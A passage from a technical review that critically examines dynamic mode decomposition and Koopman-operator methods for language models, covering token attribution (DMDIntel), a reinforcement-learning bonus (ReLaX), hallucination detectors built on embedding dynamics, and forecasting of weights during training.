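Using the change between tokens can also give an ordinary word nearly the same score as the important word before it. Suppose the feedforward output is near zero at one word, jumps to a vector v at an important word, and returns to near zero at the next. The two changes are about v and −v, which score nearly the same because the formula takes absolute values.

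### One review, word by word

One of the published examples is a negative review of a phone that makes a "constant high static shrieking noise". For Llama-3.2-3B, the recorded vectors come from layer 19. Each word's score is the sum of five numbers, one for each mode, that measure how far the output moved from the previous word. The six highest-scoring words are, in order, "going", "trash" (the last word of the review), "dont", "unable", "conference" and "shrieking".

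Joshi and colleagues obtained the reference ranking from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It has ten words: trash, unable, shrieking, static, noise, constant, dont, buy, totally and directly. DMDIntel's list includes eight of them, but it is 19 words long, and the published lists for this review contain only 21 different words in total. Picking 19 of those 21 at random would include nine of the ten on average. With Qwen3-4B, DMDIntel again lists 19 words, including all ten.

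The first ten places are more informative. With Llama, SHAP ranks six reference words in the top ten, integrated gradients five, DMDIntel four and PCA three. With Qwen, DMDIntel ranks six there, PCA and integrated gradients five each, and SHAP three. One review isn't enough to determine which method is best, but this one doesn't support Joshi and colleagues' claim that DMDIntel matches the reference most closely in both models.

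### Three datasets and three baselines

Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B on Amazon reviews, the hate-speech dataset HateXplain, and Reddit posts labelled as fake or genuine news. The classifiers were about 97% accurate on reviews and 82% to 86% accurate on the other two datasets. They then tested attribution on 1,000 texts from each dataset. The reviews were 15 to 100 tokens long, and the other texts were 15 to 70.

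Joshi and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to produce reference rankings of up to 20 words per text. Two annotators also ranked words in 100 texts from each dataset. The rankings were compared by rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to agreement near the top and equals 1 for identical rankings. The overlap was 0.61 to 0.72 between the two annotators and 0.54 to 0.70 between the annotators and GPT-4.1, so the annotators agreed with GPT-4.1 only slightly less than with each other.

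Joshi and colleagues compare DMDIntel with integrated gradients, SHAP and PCA. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient of the output as the input changes gradually from a blank to the real text. SHAP divides the credit for an answer among the tokens by averaging what each one adds to different combinations of the others. Joshi and colleagues approximate this average with gradients. For PCA, they use DMDIntel's scoring formula but replace the five modes with the first five principal components. PCA is the most important baseline here because it differs from DMDIntel only in the choice of directions.

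The main measure is recall, the share of reference words that appear among a method's top 20 tokens for reviews or top 10 for the other datasets.

| Texts | Model | Integrated gradients | SHAP | PCA | DMDIntel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | Llama | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| | Qwen | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| | Mistral | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Positive reviews | Llama | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
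| | Qwen | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| | Mistral | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Hateful posts | Llama | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| | Qwen | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| | Mistral | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Fake news | Llama | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| | Qwen | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| | Mistral | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Joshi and colleagues claim in their abstract that DMDIntel outperforms all three baselines "by far". On recall, its average lead is 20 percentage points over SHAP, 10 over integrated gradients and 3 over PCA. PCA ties with DMDIntel on negative reviews for Qwen and beats it on hateful posts for Mistral.

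DMDIntel's lead over SHAP and integrated gradients may come partly from longer word lists, since recall doesn't penalize extra words. Joshi and colleagues say DMDIntel and PCA tend to produce longer lists. When they extend the lists for fake news from 10 tokens to 20, DMDIntel and PCA reach recalls of 0.93 and 0.92 with Llama, while SHAP's rises only from 0.48 to 0.50. They don't compare the methods at equal list lengths or report the recall of randomly chosen words. The baseline figures are also inconsistent. For negative reviews with Mistral, the main table gives integrated gradients a recall of 0.62, but the appendix gives 0.67, only 0.01 below DMDIntel.

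The results are more mixed for rank-biased overlap with GPT-4.1's rankings. DMDIntel has the highest value in seven of the twelve rows, PCA in three and integrated gradients in two.

### How firm the lead over PCA is

DMDIntel can be run with or without delays and with either of two amplitude measures, which gives four settings. Joshi and colleagues report the best of the four in their main tables and describe no separate set of texts for choosing it. Delays with average amplitudes work best on reviews, while plain DMD with starting amplitudes works best on the other datasets. Using either of these settings on every dataset reduces the average lead over PCA to about two points. With plain DMD and starting amplitudes, the lead on reviews is only half a point.

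They also suggest that the hidden states for hateful posts follow a nearly Markovian process, in which the next state depends only on the present one, because plain DMD does best on those posts. But adding delays lowers recall by at most two points. Recall also measures agreement with a word list, so it is not evidence of how well one state predicts the next.

The number of modes matters more. Joshi and colleagues repeated the test on reviews, using seven modes instead of five and seven PCA components.

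| Reviews | Model | PCA, 5 | DMDIntel, 5 | PCA, 7 | DMDIntel, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Llama | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| | Qwen | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Mistral | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Positive | Llama | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| | Qwen | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| | Mistral | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The average lead drops from 2.5 points to zero. Joshi and colleagues plausibly attribute the drop to noise in the additional modes, but it means the advantage on reviews depends on stopping at five.

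The lead on fake news is the most convincing. It is 2 to 7 points in the main test and still 4 to 6 points when the similarity threshold for choosing the layer rises from 0.25 to 0.5. The paper doesn't report a seven-mode test for this dataset.

### Masking the top-ranked words

GPT-4.1 chose its words without access to the classifier, so its list reflects which words a reader would expect to matter. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility (how convincing people find it) from its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning). They argue that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgements or labels. A model may rely on a word that no reader would pick, and a faithful method would then score lower for finding it.

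The two properties can diverge on HateXplain, the dataset that DMDIntel uses. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained several small classifiers on it to attend to the words that people had marked. The classifier whose attention best matched the human marks had a token-overlap score of 0.68, and removing the words it attended to lowered its confidence by 0.41. Another had a lower overlap score, 0.50, but its confidence fell more, by 0.48.

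Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected these marks for *HateXplain* by asking two or three annotators per post to highlight the words that justified calling it hateful or offensive. Joshi and colleagues used GPT-4.1's lists instead. Using the human marks would still have measured plausibility, but without depending on another language model.

To test faithfulness, Joshi and colleagues replaced each method's top-ranked tokens with spaces and measured how many percentage points of accuracy the classifier lost. A larger loss suggests that the method found tokens the classifier was using.

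| Texts | Model | Integrated gradients | PCA | DMDIntel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | Llama | 12.2 | 13.7 | 12.6 |
| | Qwen | 15.8 | 12.7 | 10.8 |
| | Mistral | 26.8 | 19.8 | 17.8 |
| Positive reviews | Llama | 15.2 | 18.7 | 19.3 |
| | Qwen | 19.1 | 26.2 | 25.4 |
| | Mistral | 8.5 | 20.3 | 21.7 |
| Hateful posts | Llama | 50.7 | 56.9 | 45.5 |
| | Qwen | 57.0 | 47.8 | 44.3 |
| | Mistral | 34.8 | 51.2 | 44.5 |

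DMDIntel is last of the three in four of the nine rows, although Joshi and colleagues write that it "consistently ranks first or second". It is also last in four of nine cases for the classifier's confidence. PCA causes a larger loss of accuracy than DMDIntel in seven of the nine rows, so the small advantage in recall does not extend to the words the model depends on.

In an appendix, they argue that DMDIntel selects a broad set of words related to the label, whereas integrated gradients isolates a few decisive keywords. That could explain why integrated gradients does better on hateful posts with Llama and Qwen, but not why DMDIntel sometimes does worse than PCA, which produces similarly broad lists. The masking test also lacks a control with randomly chosen words, so it is hard to tell how much of each drop in performance comes from damaging the text.

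DMDIntel is fast because it needs only one pass through the model and no gradients. For a fake-news post, it takes 0.36 seconds with Llama, compared with 5.86 for integrated gradients and 1.66 for SHAP. PCA also needs only one pass, and takes 0.73 seconds in the paper's implementation.

### What the dynamics contribute

DMDIntel's matrix links vectors that do not affect each other. Replacing layer 19's feedforward output at one token with zeros would not change that layer's output at the next token. The fit also lacks the input term that DMD with control would include for the incoming word, so a mode could reflect a reviewer's word order as easily as anything the model does with the words.

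Each fit also uses a single text of at most 100 tokens, with vectors of 2,560 to 4,096 numbers. A full-rank fit would therefore almost always be exact, whatever the order of the tokens. Joshi and colleagues report that the modes reconstruct the hidden states with a relative error between 0.06 and 0.13, and take this as a sign that the linear approximation is accurate. But they measure the error on the states used for the fit, so it cannot show whether the matrix would predict the next word's state.

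They don't report the truncation rank. According to PyDMD's *DMD Operator* documentation, the software they used can choose a rank automatically, accept a fixed one or skip truncation. By default it also returns projected modes, which are combinations of the retained singular directions. At rank five, the five modes of plain DMD would span the same space as the five leading singular directions, so they would differ from uncentred PCA only in the placement of the axes within that space.

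DMD could also beat PCA for reasons unrelated to time. Its modes are not orthogonal, so the ranking may count the same change several times. Both modes in a conjugate pair give a token the same score, so the pair counts twice. If the cutoff at five modes splits a pair, the mode that is kept still covers the plane the two share, so DMDIntel uses six dimensions while PCA uses five.

The choice of algorithm could also be improved. *PyDMD* (Ichinaga, Andreuzzi and colleagues, 2024) advises against exact DMD for most real data and recommends a version of optimized DMD that repeats the fit on random subsets of the snapshots.

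Other work suggests there may be useful structure along the tokens. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that how sharply the path of hidden states bends over recent tokens predicts how uncertain the model is about the next one. A model trained to have straighter paths was less uncertain on every dataset. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) predicts the next state by extending a straight line through the states at the last few words, then measures the error. Lines through three words worked better than longer ones, and the paper concludes that the structure is strictly local. One matrix for a whole review may be too coarse to capture such local structure.

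### Tests that would isolate the effect of order

Joshi and colleagues do not report a control that shuffles the order of the recorded states. The simplest one would shuffle the states before the DMD fit, compute the five modes, and score the tokens with the original changes hₜ − hₜ₋₁. If recall on fake news stayed near 0.76, the order of the states would have contributed nothing to the modes.

Shuffling the words and rerunning the model changes the states themselves, so it tests something different. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) uses this control with 600 texts in Gemma-2-27B to separate the effect of meaningful text from the effect of the words alone.

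It would also help to compare DMDIntel with two simpler baselines, the length of hₜ − hₜ₋₁, which uses no modes, and the same score with five random directions in place of the modes. If either did as well as DMDIntel, a large change in the feedforward output would be enough to find the words. The amplitude ranking and the number of modes should be fixed on separate texts, and every method should return the same number of words.

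Testing faithfulness requires texts for which the cause of the answer is known. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) hid a made-up password in a long irrelevant passage and asked a language model for it. A faithful method should then score only the instructions, the sentence with the password and the question. Beyond 2,000 tokens, several established methods did little better than a naive method that scores every token equally.

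For a classifier, one could fine-tune the model on texts in which an invented word always determines the label, and confirm that changing the word changes the answer. DMDIntel would have to rank that word first more often than PCA, the shuffled fit and the plain size of the change do. The word should appear in different positions, because the starting amplitude depends on the first token and each later token's score depends on the token before it.

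## Spectra of text as it is generated

When a language model generates text, each token it produces becomes part of its next input. Its hidden states are therefore closer to an autonomous system than when the model processes a review, as in DMDIntel. Researchers have fitted linear operators to these states and to the finished text, to improve training or detect false statements. An operator can be useful for either purpose without describing how the model computes.

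### A training bonus for varied eigenvalues

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The usual algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of solutions to each problem. A solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, with rewards of 1 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes solutions with positive advantages more likely.

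The model's next-token predictions also become more confident, so their entropy (how widely the probability is spread across tokens) falls and the model stops sampling alternatives. A common remedy is to add a reward bonus for higher entropy. In *ReLaX*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that low entropy is only a symptom of hidden states that have settled into rigid patterns, and they compute a bonus from the hidden states instead.

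The state is the last layer's hidden state x, and one time step is one generated token. The dictionary has 50 observables,

g(x) = σ(Wx),

where W is a matrix of weights and σ, the sigmoid function, squeezes each entry to between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues train W once, on hidden states from the model before reinforcement learning, with the residual-minimizing method of *ResKoopNet*. They then freeze it. For each solution they fit a 50 by 50 matrix by least squares and compute its dynamic spectral dispersion, the variance of the eigenvalues' moduli:

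DSD = Var(|λ₁|, …, |λ₅₀|).

Solutions can be up to 3,072 tokens long, so most fits probably have far more transitions than observables and avoid the perfect fit that short texts produce automatically.

For a group of R solutions with advantages Aᵢ, the new term in the training objective is

L = log[(1/R) Σᵢ exp(−max(Aᵢ, 0) · DSDᵢ)].

L falls when the DSD of a better-than-average solution rises, and the DSD of the other solutions has no effect. A second term penalizes drift from the model's original behaviour, but only on solutions whose DSD exceeds 10. The paper adds both terms to an objective that it maximizes, which would lower DSD and encourage drift. The signs are presumably a misprint, since the training curves show DSD staying higher than under plain GRPO.

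### What the dispersion measures

DSD ignores the eigenvalues' angles. A system with 25 lasting oscillations, each at a different frequency, has 50 eigenvalues of modulus 1 and a DSD of zero, so by this measure it is as rigid as a system that never changes.

The threshold of 10 is also strange, because the variance of moduli between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25. A variance of 10 requires at least one modulus above 6, which means a pattern that grows more than sixfold with every token. Sums of 50 numbers between 0 and 1 cannot keep growing like that, so such an eigenvalue must be spurious. Zhang and colleagues found that without the threshold, DSD kept growing until training collapsed after about 50 steps. The bonus can evidently reward fitting errors. Training W to minimize residuals does not prevent this, because W stays fixed while the model changes, and no step removes high-residual eigenvalues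 before the variance is computed.

### Results on reasoning benchmarks

On six sets of mathematics problems, ReLaX beats GRPO for all five base models. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Base model | Before training | GRPO | ReLaX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.9 | 30.4 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.4 | 40.6 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 | 43.9 | 57.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 18.1 | 27.1 | 32.4 |
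| Qwen3-4B | 29.1 | 44.1 | 52.4 |

The paper's averages for the three Qwen2.5 models are too low because they divide the sum of six scores by seven. With that corrected, ReLaX leads FR3E, the strongest earlier method with a full set of scores, by 5.0 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On Qwen2.5-7B, almost all of the lead comes from two years of the AMC competition, where ReLaX is about 16 points ahead. It trails FR3E in both years of the harder AIME. Many of the baseline figures come from other groups' papers or released models, so differences in training data could account for part of the gap.

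Models that can read images improved too. Across seven benchmarks, the 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL went from 39.8 to 48.1 and the 7B version from 47.9 to 53.2, slightly above the 52.5 scored by VL-Rethinker, the previous best 7B model. Computing the bonus makes each training step 10% to 12% slower.

### Is it more than an entropy bonus?

Zhang and colleagues compared ReLaX with two methods that act on token probabilities, using the 3B image model. Ordinary entropy regularization raised both entropy and DSD, but performance fell. KL-Cov, which restrains the tokens that contribute most to the loss of entropy, gave modest gains, although DSD still declined. ReLaX outperformed both, particularly on benchmarks that depend most on the image. KL-Cov was more competitive on mathematical benchmarks with images.

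A higher DSD is therefore not enough to improve reasoning, and some improvement is possible without it. The ablations support this. When the bonus was not weighted by advantage, wrong solutions also earned it, training collapsed, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B ended up worse than before training. Applying the drift penalty to every solution, instead of only those with a high DSD, also lowered accuracy. A bonus coefficient of 0.1 gave the highest reward, 0.3 was barely better than plain GRPO, and 1.0 was harmful.

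Entropy rose with the coefficient, and the bonus could have raised it directly. The tokens of a solution are already fixed when the weights are updated, so the bonus acts by changing the hidden states the model computes for them. The last hidden state also determines the probabilities of the next token, so changing it can easily spread those probabilities out.

Testing an entropy bonus with the same advantage weighting and selective penalty would separate the two explanations. Shuffling each solution's hidden states as a control would also help. If either worked as well as ReLaX, the gains would come from selecting good solutions or from the spread of the states, not from their dynamics.

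Zhang and colleagues tested a training signal, and it worked. They did not test whether the eigenvalues describe reasoning. They also observed that a solution's DSD does not correlate strongly with whether the solution is correct, which counts against a simple version of that idea.

### The earlier study with residual filtering

ReLaX cites *KoopSTD* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a study from the same laboratory, as evidence that residual DMD suits the hidden states of language models. *KoopSTD* measures how similar two dynamical systems are. It first applies a short-time Fourier transform, which cuts a recording into windows and measures how strong each frequency is in each window. It then runs DMD on the result, discards modes with large residuals, and compares the remaining spectra. Rotating the state space, reordering its axes or rescaling all of them equally does not change the comparison.

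The method's main tests used systems whose differences were known in advance, including the Lorenz equations (a standard model of chaos) at several parameter settings and small recurrent networks trained to remember switches. The tests on language models were exploratory. In their slides on ReLaX, Zhang and colleagues describe the data as last-layer hidden states of GPT-2. The spectra for different instructions clustered tightly in larger models and scattered in smaller ones, which they call a "dynamical scaling law".

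This analysis describes hidden states and is not presented as a detector or a training signal. The coherence across inputs could have causes other than dynamics. If a few large, nearly constant components dominate a model's states, every text will give similar spectra regardless of how the model processes it. A shuffle control would show how much of the clustering depends on dynamics.

### Sentence embeddings of true and false biographies

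Users cannot access the hidden states of models that companies offer only as a service. They can still pass the finished text through an embedding model, a separate network that turns text into vectors, and treat those vectors as the trajectory. *Representations Matter* (Akrout, 2023) uses this method to study hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce.

Akrout compared 238 biographies written by GPT-3 with the Wikipedia passages about the same people. Annotators had marked each GPT-3 sentence as accurate, slightly inaccurate or badly inaccurate. Akrout turned every sentence into a 384-dimensional vector, treated each sentence as a time step, and ran DMD on each passage. GPT-3's text had a lower rank than Wikipedia's. Where GPT-3 had been badly wrong, the Wikipedia passages had more modes, many of them complex, and more of these lasted from sentence to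 sentence. Akrout concluded that hallucination occurs when the few modes of the generated text approximate the many modes of the true text, and that the model's internal representations are part of the cause.

Akrout does not compare passages of equal length, and length could produce much of this pattern. GPT-3's biographies average eight sentences, which gives seven transitions between 384-dimensional vectors, and a passage cannot have more nonzero eigenvalues than transitions. Eight unrelated sentence vectors would give eigenvalues with a typical modulus of about 0.63, by the calculation used earlier for random vectors, and twenty would give about 0.84. A longer Wikipedia passage would therefore seem to have more modes and slower decay even if its sentences were in random order.

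The study tested neither claim. It did not compute a detection score, and a detector that relied on the Wikipedia passage would be unnecessary, because anyone with the passage could check the facts directly. The spectra also cannot show that GPT-3's representations are at fault, because the vectors came from a different network.

### A detector built from two linear models

The successor to that work is a real detector. Wilson and Akrout (2026), in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, use one vector per token and proceed as follows:

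1. Collect responses that people have labelled as correct or hallucinated, and run them through an embedding model.
2. Reduce each token's vector to its 500 leading singular directions, and add products of up to four of the most dominant components.
3. Fit one EDMD matrix to the correct responses and another to the hallucinated ones.
4. For a new response, use each matrix to predict every token's vector from the one before.
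5. Subtract the total error of the "correct" matrix from that of the "hallucinated" one, and flag the response if the difference is below a threshold.

The total error is the square root of the summed squared errors. Nothing in the procedure uses an eigenvalue or a mode.

Wilson and Akrout tried five embedding models on three datasets: news summaries (HaluEval), the GPT-3 biographies (WikiBio), and answers on subjects such as mathematics and science (FELM). The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinations flagged and the share of correct text left unflagged. Random guessing scores 50%.

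| Embedding model | HaluEval | WikiBio | FELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jina-v5-Nano | 80.1% | 65.2% | 63.5% |
| F2LLM | 84.6% | 65.7% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-Embed | 85.2% | 66.4% | 67.7% |
| Mistral | 94.2% | 69.3% | 67.0% |
| Llama-3 | 99.3% | 65.6% | 68.4% |

They chose each threshold to maximize the score on the test data, so all of these figures are somewhat optimistic.

The near-perfect result on HaluEval is probably largely due to who wrote the summaries. The correct ones came with the original news articles, whereas ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated ones, so a detector can succeed by recognizing ChatGPT's style. In WikiBio, where GPT-3 wrote both the true and the false sentences, the same Llama-3 detector scores 65.6%, down from 99.3% on HaluEval.

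The baselines on the other two datasets are weak or old. On FELM, the detector's best balanced accuracy is 68.4%, compared with 67.1% for a GPT-4 model from March 2023. GPT-4 has the higher F1 score (which combines precision and recall), at 48.3 compared with 44.8. The test set contains only 100 responses, so the 1.3-point gap in balanced accuracy is weak evidence that the detector is better.

On WikiBio, Wilson and Akrout compare their detector with SelfCheckGPT, which samples several answers to the same question and flags statements that vary between them. Measured by area under the precision-recall curve, the detector averages 83.4 over the five embedding models for false sentences, and SelfCheckGPT scores 82.0. For true sentences, SelfCheckGPT scores 44.2 and the detector 39.5. These SelfCheckGPT scores match those its developers published for their weakest variant. Their strongest variant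 scored about 93 and 67 on the same two tasks, though it needs many more calls to a language model. SelfCheckGPT also needs no labelled examples, while the detector was trained on 206 of the 238 biographies.

### Do true and false text move differently?

Wilson and Akrout explain the results by proposing that true and false responses evolve on different surfaces in the model's state space. But the detector would also work without any dynamics. If each token's vector were unrelated to the one before, but hallucinated text had a slightly different average vector, each matrix would learn to predict roughly the average for its own class. Comparing the errors would then show which average the response is closer to, which an ordinary classifier on averaged token vectors could also do. Wilson and Akrout plot the two leading singular components to show that static differences are too small to separate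 the classes, but the detector uses 500 components.

Wilson and Akrout also removed Llama-3's restriction that a token can draw only on earlier tokens. Each vector therefore contains information about the words after it, so predicting the next vector is not a forecast in the usual sense.

Their most surprising evidence is that matrices fitted with one embedding model sometimes work on vectors from another, even though the two models' coordinates are unrelated. They suggest that truth and hallucination have signatures common to all embeddings. On WikiBio, the average balanced accuracy across embedding models is 53.9%. Random scores would average about 54% on the same test set, which has 32 biographies of about eight sentences each, with 73% of the sentences false, because the threshold is chosen after seeing the answers.

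HaluEval has 8,000 test entries, so this effect is much smaller there, and transfer of up to 63.0% is real. But the total error grows with the square root of a response's length. If a mismatched pair of matrices favours one class at every token, the difference in error also grows with length, and the threshold separates long summaries from short ones. Averaging the error per token would remove this dependence on length.

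The study therefore tested detection, and the results were useful but modest when one model wrote both kinds of text. To support its claim about separate dynamics, the study would need to compare its results with those from shuffled tokens and from a classifier that ignores token order.

### From prompt to response in one step

Chowdhury, Chen and Edelman (2026), in *Using Composition Operators to Linearize LLM Semantic Transformations*, drop time altogether. They treat the model as a single function L from prompts to responses. A composition operator C takes a feature f of responses, such as one embedding coordinate, and turns it into a feature of prompts:

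(Cf)(x) = f(L(x)).

This is the definition of the Koopman operator, except that L need not map a space to itself. Eigenvalues are defined only for operators that do, so Chowdhury and colleagues use singular values instead.

In practice, the finite approximation is a linear regression from prompt embeddings to response embeddings. The paper used 220 prompts for each of three tasks, collected answers from people and from four small language models, and kept 25 principal components each for the prompts and the responses. As a control, it paired prompts with responses at random. The table gives results for whitened embeddings, where the singular values are canonical correlations. A value of 1 means that some combination of prompt features perfectly predicts a combination of response features.

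| Task | Mean singular value | Mean squared singular value |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 0.787 | 0.677 |
| Brainstorming | 0.706 | 0.562 |
| Creative writing | 0.680 | 0.531 |
| Random pairs | 0.303 | 0.126 |

The mean squared value is the share of variance in the response components that the regression explains on the data it was fitted to. It is clearly higher for real pairs than for random ones, so the regression captures more than chance. Each fit used 200 pairs and 25 predictors, so chance would explain 25/199, or 0.126, of the variance, which matches the value for random pairs. After correcting for chance, the regression explains roughly 63% of the variance for summarization and 46% for creative writing.

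Chowdhury and colleagues interpret the differences as a measure of how open-ended a task is. The spectrum can be described more simply as a measure of how much of the prompt's subject matter remains in the answer. A program that repeated the prompt would score 1 throughout. People and the four models produced similar spectra within each task, which suggests that the result depends more on the task than on who or what performs it.

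The test therefore supports using the spectrum to compare tasks. It does not show how a language model gets from prompt to response, and any system that stays on topic would probably produce similar numbers. Chowdhury and colleagues also hope to predict the behaviour of chains of models by multiplying their operators, but leave that to future work.

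## Forecasting weights during training

A language model's weights change at every step of training. If a linear operator could predict those changes, developers could skip some of the training.

### The optimizer as the map

At each training step, the update rule, called the optimizer, turns the current weights into new ones:

w(t+1) = T(w(t)),

where T stands for the whole update. Possible observables include a single weight, the training loss, and the activations on a fixed set of inputs.

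Dogra (2020), in *Dynamical Systems and Neural Networks*, proposed "Koopman training", which means training normally for a while, fitting an operator to the recorded weights, and then using the operator instead of the optimizer to update the weights. Dogra expected this to work best once the weights are close enough to a minimum to be drawn towards it. Dogra also suggested treating the components of the loss as the state and a weight as the observable. This is harder to justify because many sets of weights have the same loss, so the loss does not determine how training proceeds.

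The operator needs no training examples, so each step is only a matrix multiplication. But a single matrix for a network with a million weights would have a trillion entries, so Dogra suggested a separate matrix for the weights that enter each neuron. One forecast step then takes about m⁴ operations in a network of m layers with m neurons each, while an ordinary training step on a batch of j examples takes at least about jm³. The forecast takes fewer operations when the batch contains more examples than a neuron has inputs.

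### One weight and three snapshots

Suppose a weight starts at 12 and closes a tenth of the remaining distance to its limit, 2, at every step. This is the bowl-shaped error surface from the first section, with curvature 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. The first three snapshots are 12, 11 and 10.1. The changes are −1 and −0.9, so each change is 0.9 times the one before. Adding up all the future changes gives the limit, 12 − 1/(1 − 0.9) = 2, and the forecast is

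w(t) = 2 + 10 · 0.9ᵗ.

The forecast for step 20 is 3.22, the same value that training reaches. In Koopman terms, the dictionary contains w and the constant 1, and the fitted eigenvalues are 0.9 and 1. The constant is essential because an operator on w alone can only multiply w by a fixed factor, so it cannot forecast a decay towards 2.

If the learning rate is halved after step 10, the weight closes only a twentieth of the remaining distance per step and reaches 4.09 at step 20, while the forecast is still 3.22. The forecast has the right limit but approaches it too fast. The forecast is worse if the change falls inside the fitting window. From the snapshots at steps 9, 10 and 11, the same calculation gives a factor of 0.45 and a limit of 5.17.

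A little batch noise can do as much harm. If the second snapshot were 11.05 instead of 11, the two changes would be equal and the forecast would be a straight line that reaches −7 at step 20. More snapshots average out some of the noise, but a longer window is more likely to include a change in the learning rate or the error surface.

### One operator per neuron

Dogra and Redman (2020), in *Optimizing Neural Networks via Koopman Operator Theory*, tested the proposal on two small networks. One solves differential equations and has layers of 1, 10, 10 and 2 units, with 152 weights and biases in total. They trained it from 25 random starts with each of Adam, Adagrad and Adadelta, which are optimizers that adapt the step size for every weight. They fitted the operators to steps 35,000 to 45,000 of a 60,000-step run, so the forecast covered at most 15,000 steps. Each operator handled at most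 11 numbers (the weights into one neuron and its bias), which avoids the exact-fit problem because there were far more snapshots (10,000) than numbers.

The other network classifies MNIST digits and has 16,750 weights and biases. Each neuron in its first hidden layer has 785 incoming weights and biases, and Dogra and Redman split these into groups of 157. They fitted the operators to epochs 3 to 5 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and forecast the next two epochs, or 1,876 training steps.

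| Network | Optimizer | Runs where the forecast lowered the loss | Ordinary steps matched per forecast step | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation solver | Adam | 84% | 0.85 | 98 times |
| Equation solver | Adagrad | 92% | 1.00 | 132 times |
| Equation solver | Adadelta | 100% | 1.00 | 141 times |
| MNIST classifier | Adadelta | 100% | 0.97 | 15 times |

The last two columns are medians. A value of 1.00 in the fourth column means the forecast lowered the loss as much as the same number of ordinary steps would have. The forecasts of individual weights were also accurate. In the ten best-predicted Adadelta runs of the equation solver, the median error was 0.44% of the distance the weight had moved.

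The speed-ups apply only to the forecast window. The equation solver needed 45,000 ordinary steps first, so the whole run could be at most 1.33 times faster, even if the forecast took no time. The MNIST network got seven epochs in the time of five, a speed-up of at most 1.4 times.

It is also unclear whether the operators were necessary, because Dogra and Redman don't report how well a straight-line forecast would have done on either the solver or the MNIST network. They acknowledge that by the start of the forecast, the solver's weights under Adadelta were mostly moving in straight lines, but stress that their method does not fit lines and that the MNIST weights followed curves.

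A low loss does not guarantee an accurate forecast. In a supplementary experiment, a tiny network learned the task faster with forecast weights than with ordinary training. The forecast weights grew or shrank too quickly, but this was harmless because the task only required some weights to exceed 1 and the others to fall below a half. When Dogra and Redman added inputs, so that fewer weights changed together, the operators that covered several weights performed worse.

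### Modes as a guide to training decisions

In *Applications of Koopman Mode Analysis to Neural Networks*, Manojlović, Fonoberova and colleagues (2020) used Koopman eigenvalues and modes to make decisions about training rather than to replace it. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST for 1,000 epochs, recording one snapshot per epoch. They computed one set of modes from the training loss in delay coordinates and another from the full weight vector.

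Manojlović and colleagues first used the eigenvalues to decide when to stop training. With 40 or 50 snapshots, the important eigenvalues lay near 0, which indicates fast change. As they included more epochs, up to 500, important eigenvalues appeared near 1, which they take as a sign that training is nearing a fixed point and can end.

But weights that converge to any nonzero limit produce an eigenvalue of 1, as the single weight above did, however far they are from that limit. The network also has more than 65,000 weights, so a full-rank fit to 500 snapshots would generally be exact. In two of the three initialization schemes, the loss on test images eventually rose, which is the usual reason to stop early. The loss on held-out images shows this directly, unlike the training loss or the weights.

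Manojlović and colleagues also used the modes to choose which weights to remove. They rebuilt the weights from the mode with eigenvalue 1 and any modes with a larger starting amplitude, then permanently set to zero the weights that came out small. This removed about 75% of the weights, and after more training the loss was similar to that of the full network or better. The mode with eigenvalue 1 approximates the values the weights are converging to, so the method resembles ordinary pruning by size, applied to forecast weights instead of current ones. They don't compare it with removing the weights that are smallest at the time, which would show whether the modes help.

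Researchers also used DMD to choose the depth of a layered support-vector model, a different kind of learner, from the frequencies in the signal it had to fit. DMD and the Fourier transform often gave different depths. For the function x + x² + x³, DMD gave one layer, which left an error of 8, while the Fourier transform gave two, which left an error of 0.14.

### Where the linear model breaks down

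Turjeman, Berkov and colleagues (2022), in *The Underlying Correlated Dynamics in Neural Training*, applied Dogra and Redman's per-neuron operators to networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. DMD could model the training of simple networks under plain gradient descent, but it failed when the training used augmentation, the standard practice of randomly flipping and cropping the images. At rank 10 the model did not reproduce the training run, and at rank 90 it was unstable and oscillated. With the deeper network ResNet18, DMD failed even without augmentation. These tests reconstructed recorded training, which should be easier than forecasting.

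Turjeman and colleagues explain the effect of augmentation with linear regression. For one weight w, an input x and a target y, a gradient step with learning rate η gives

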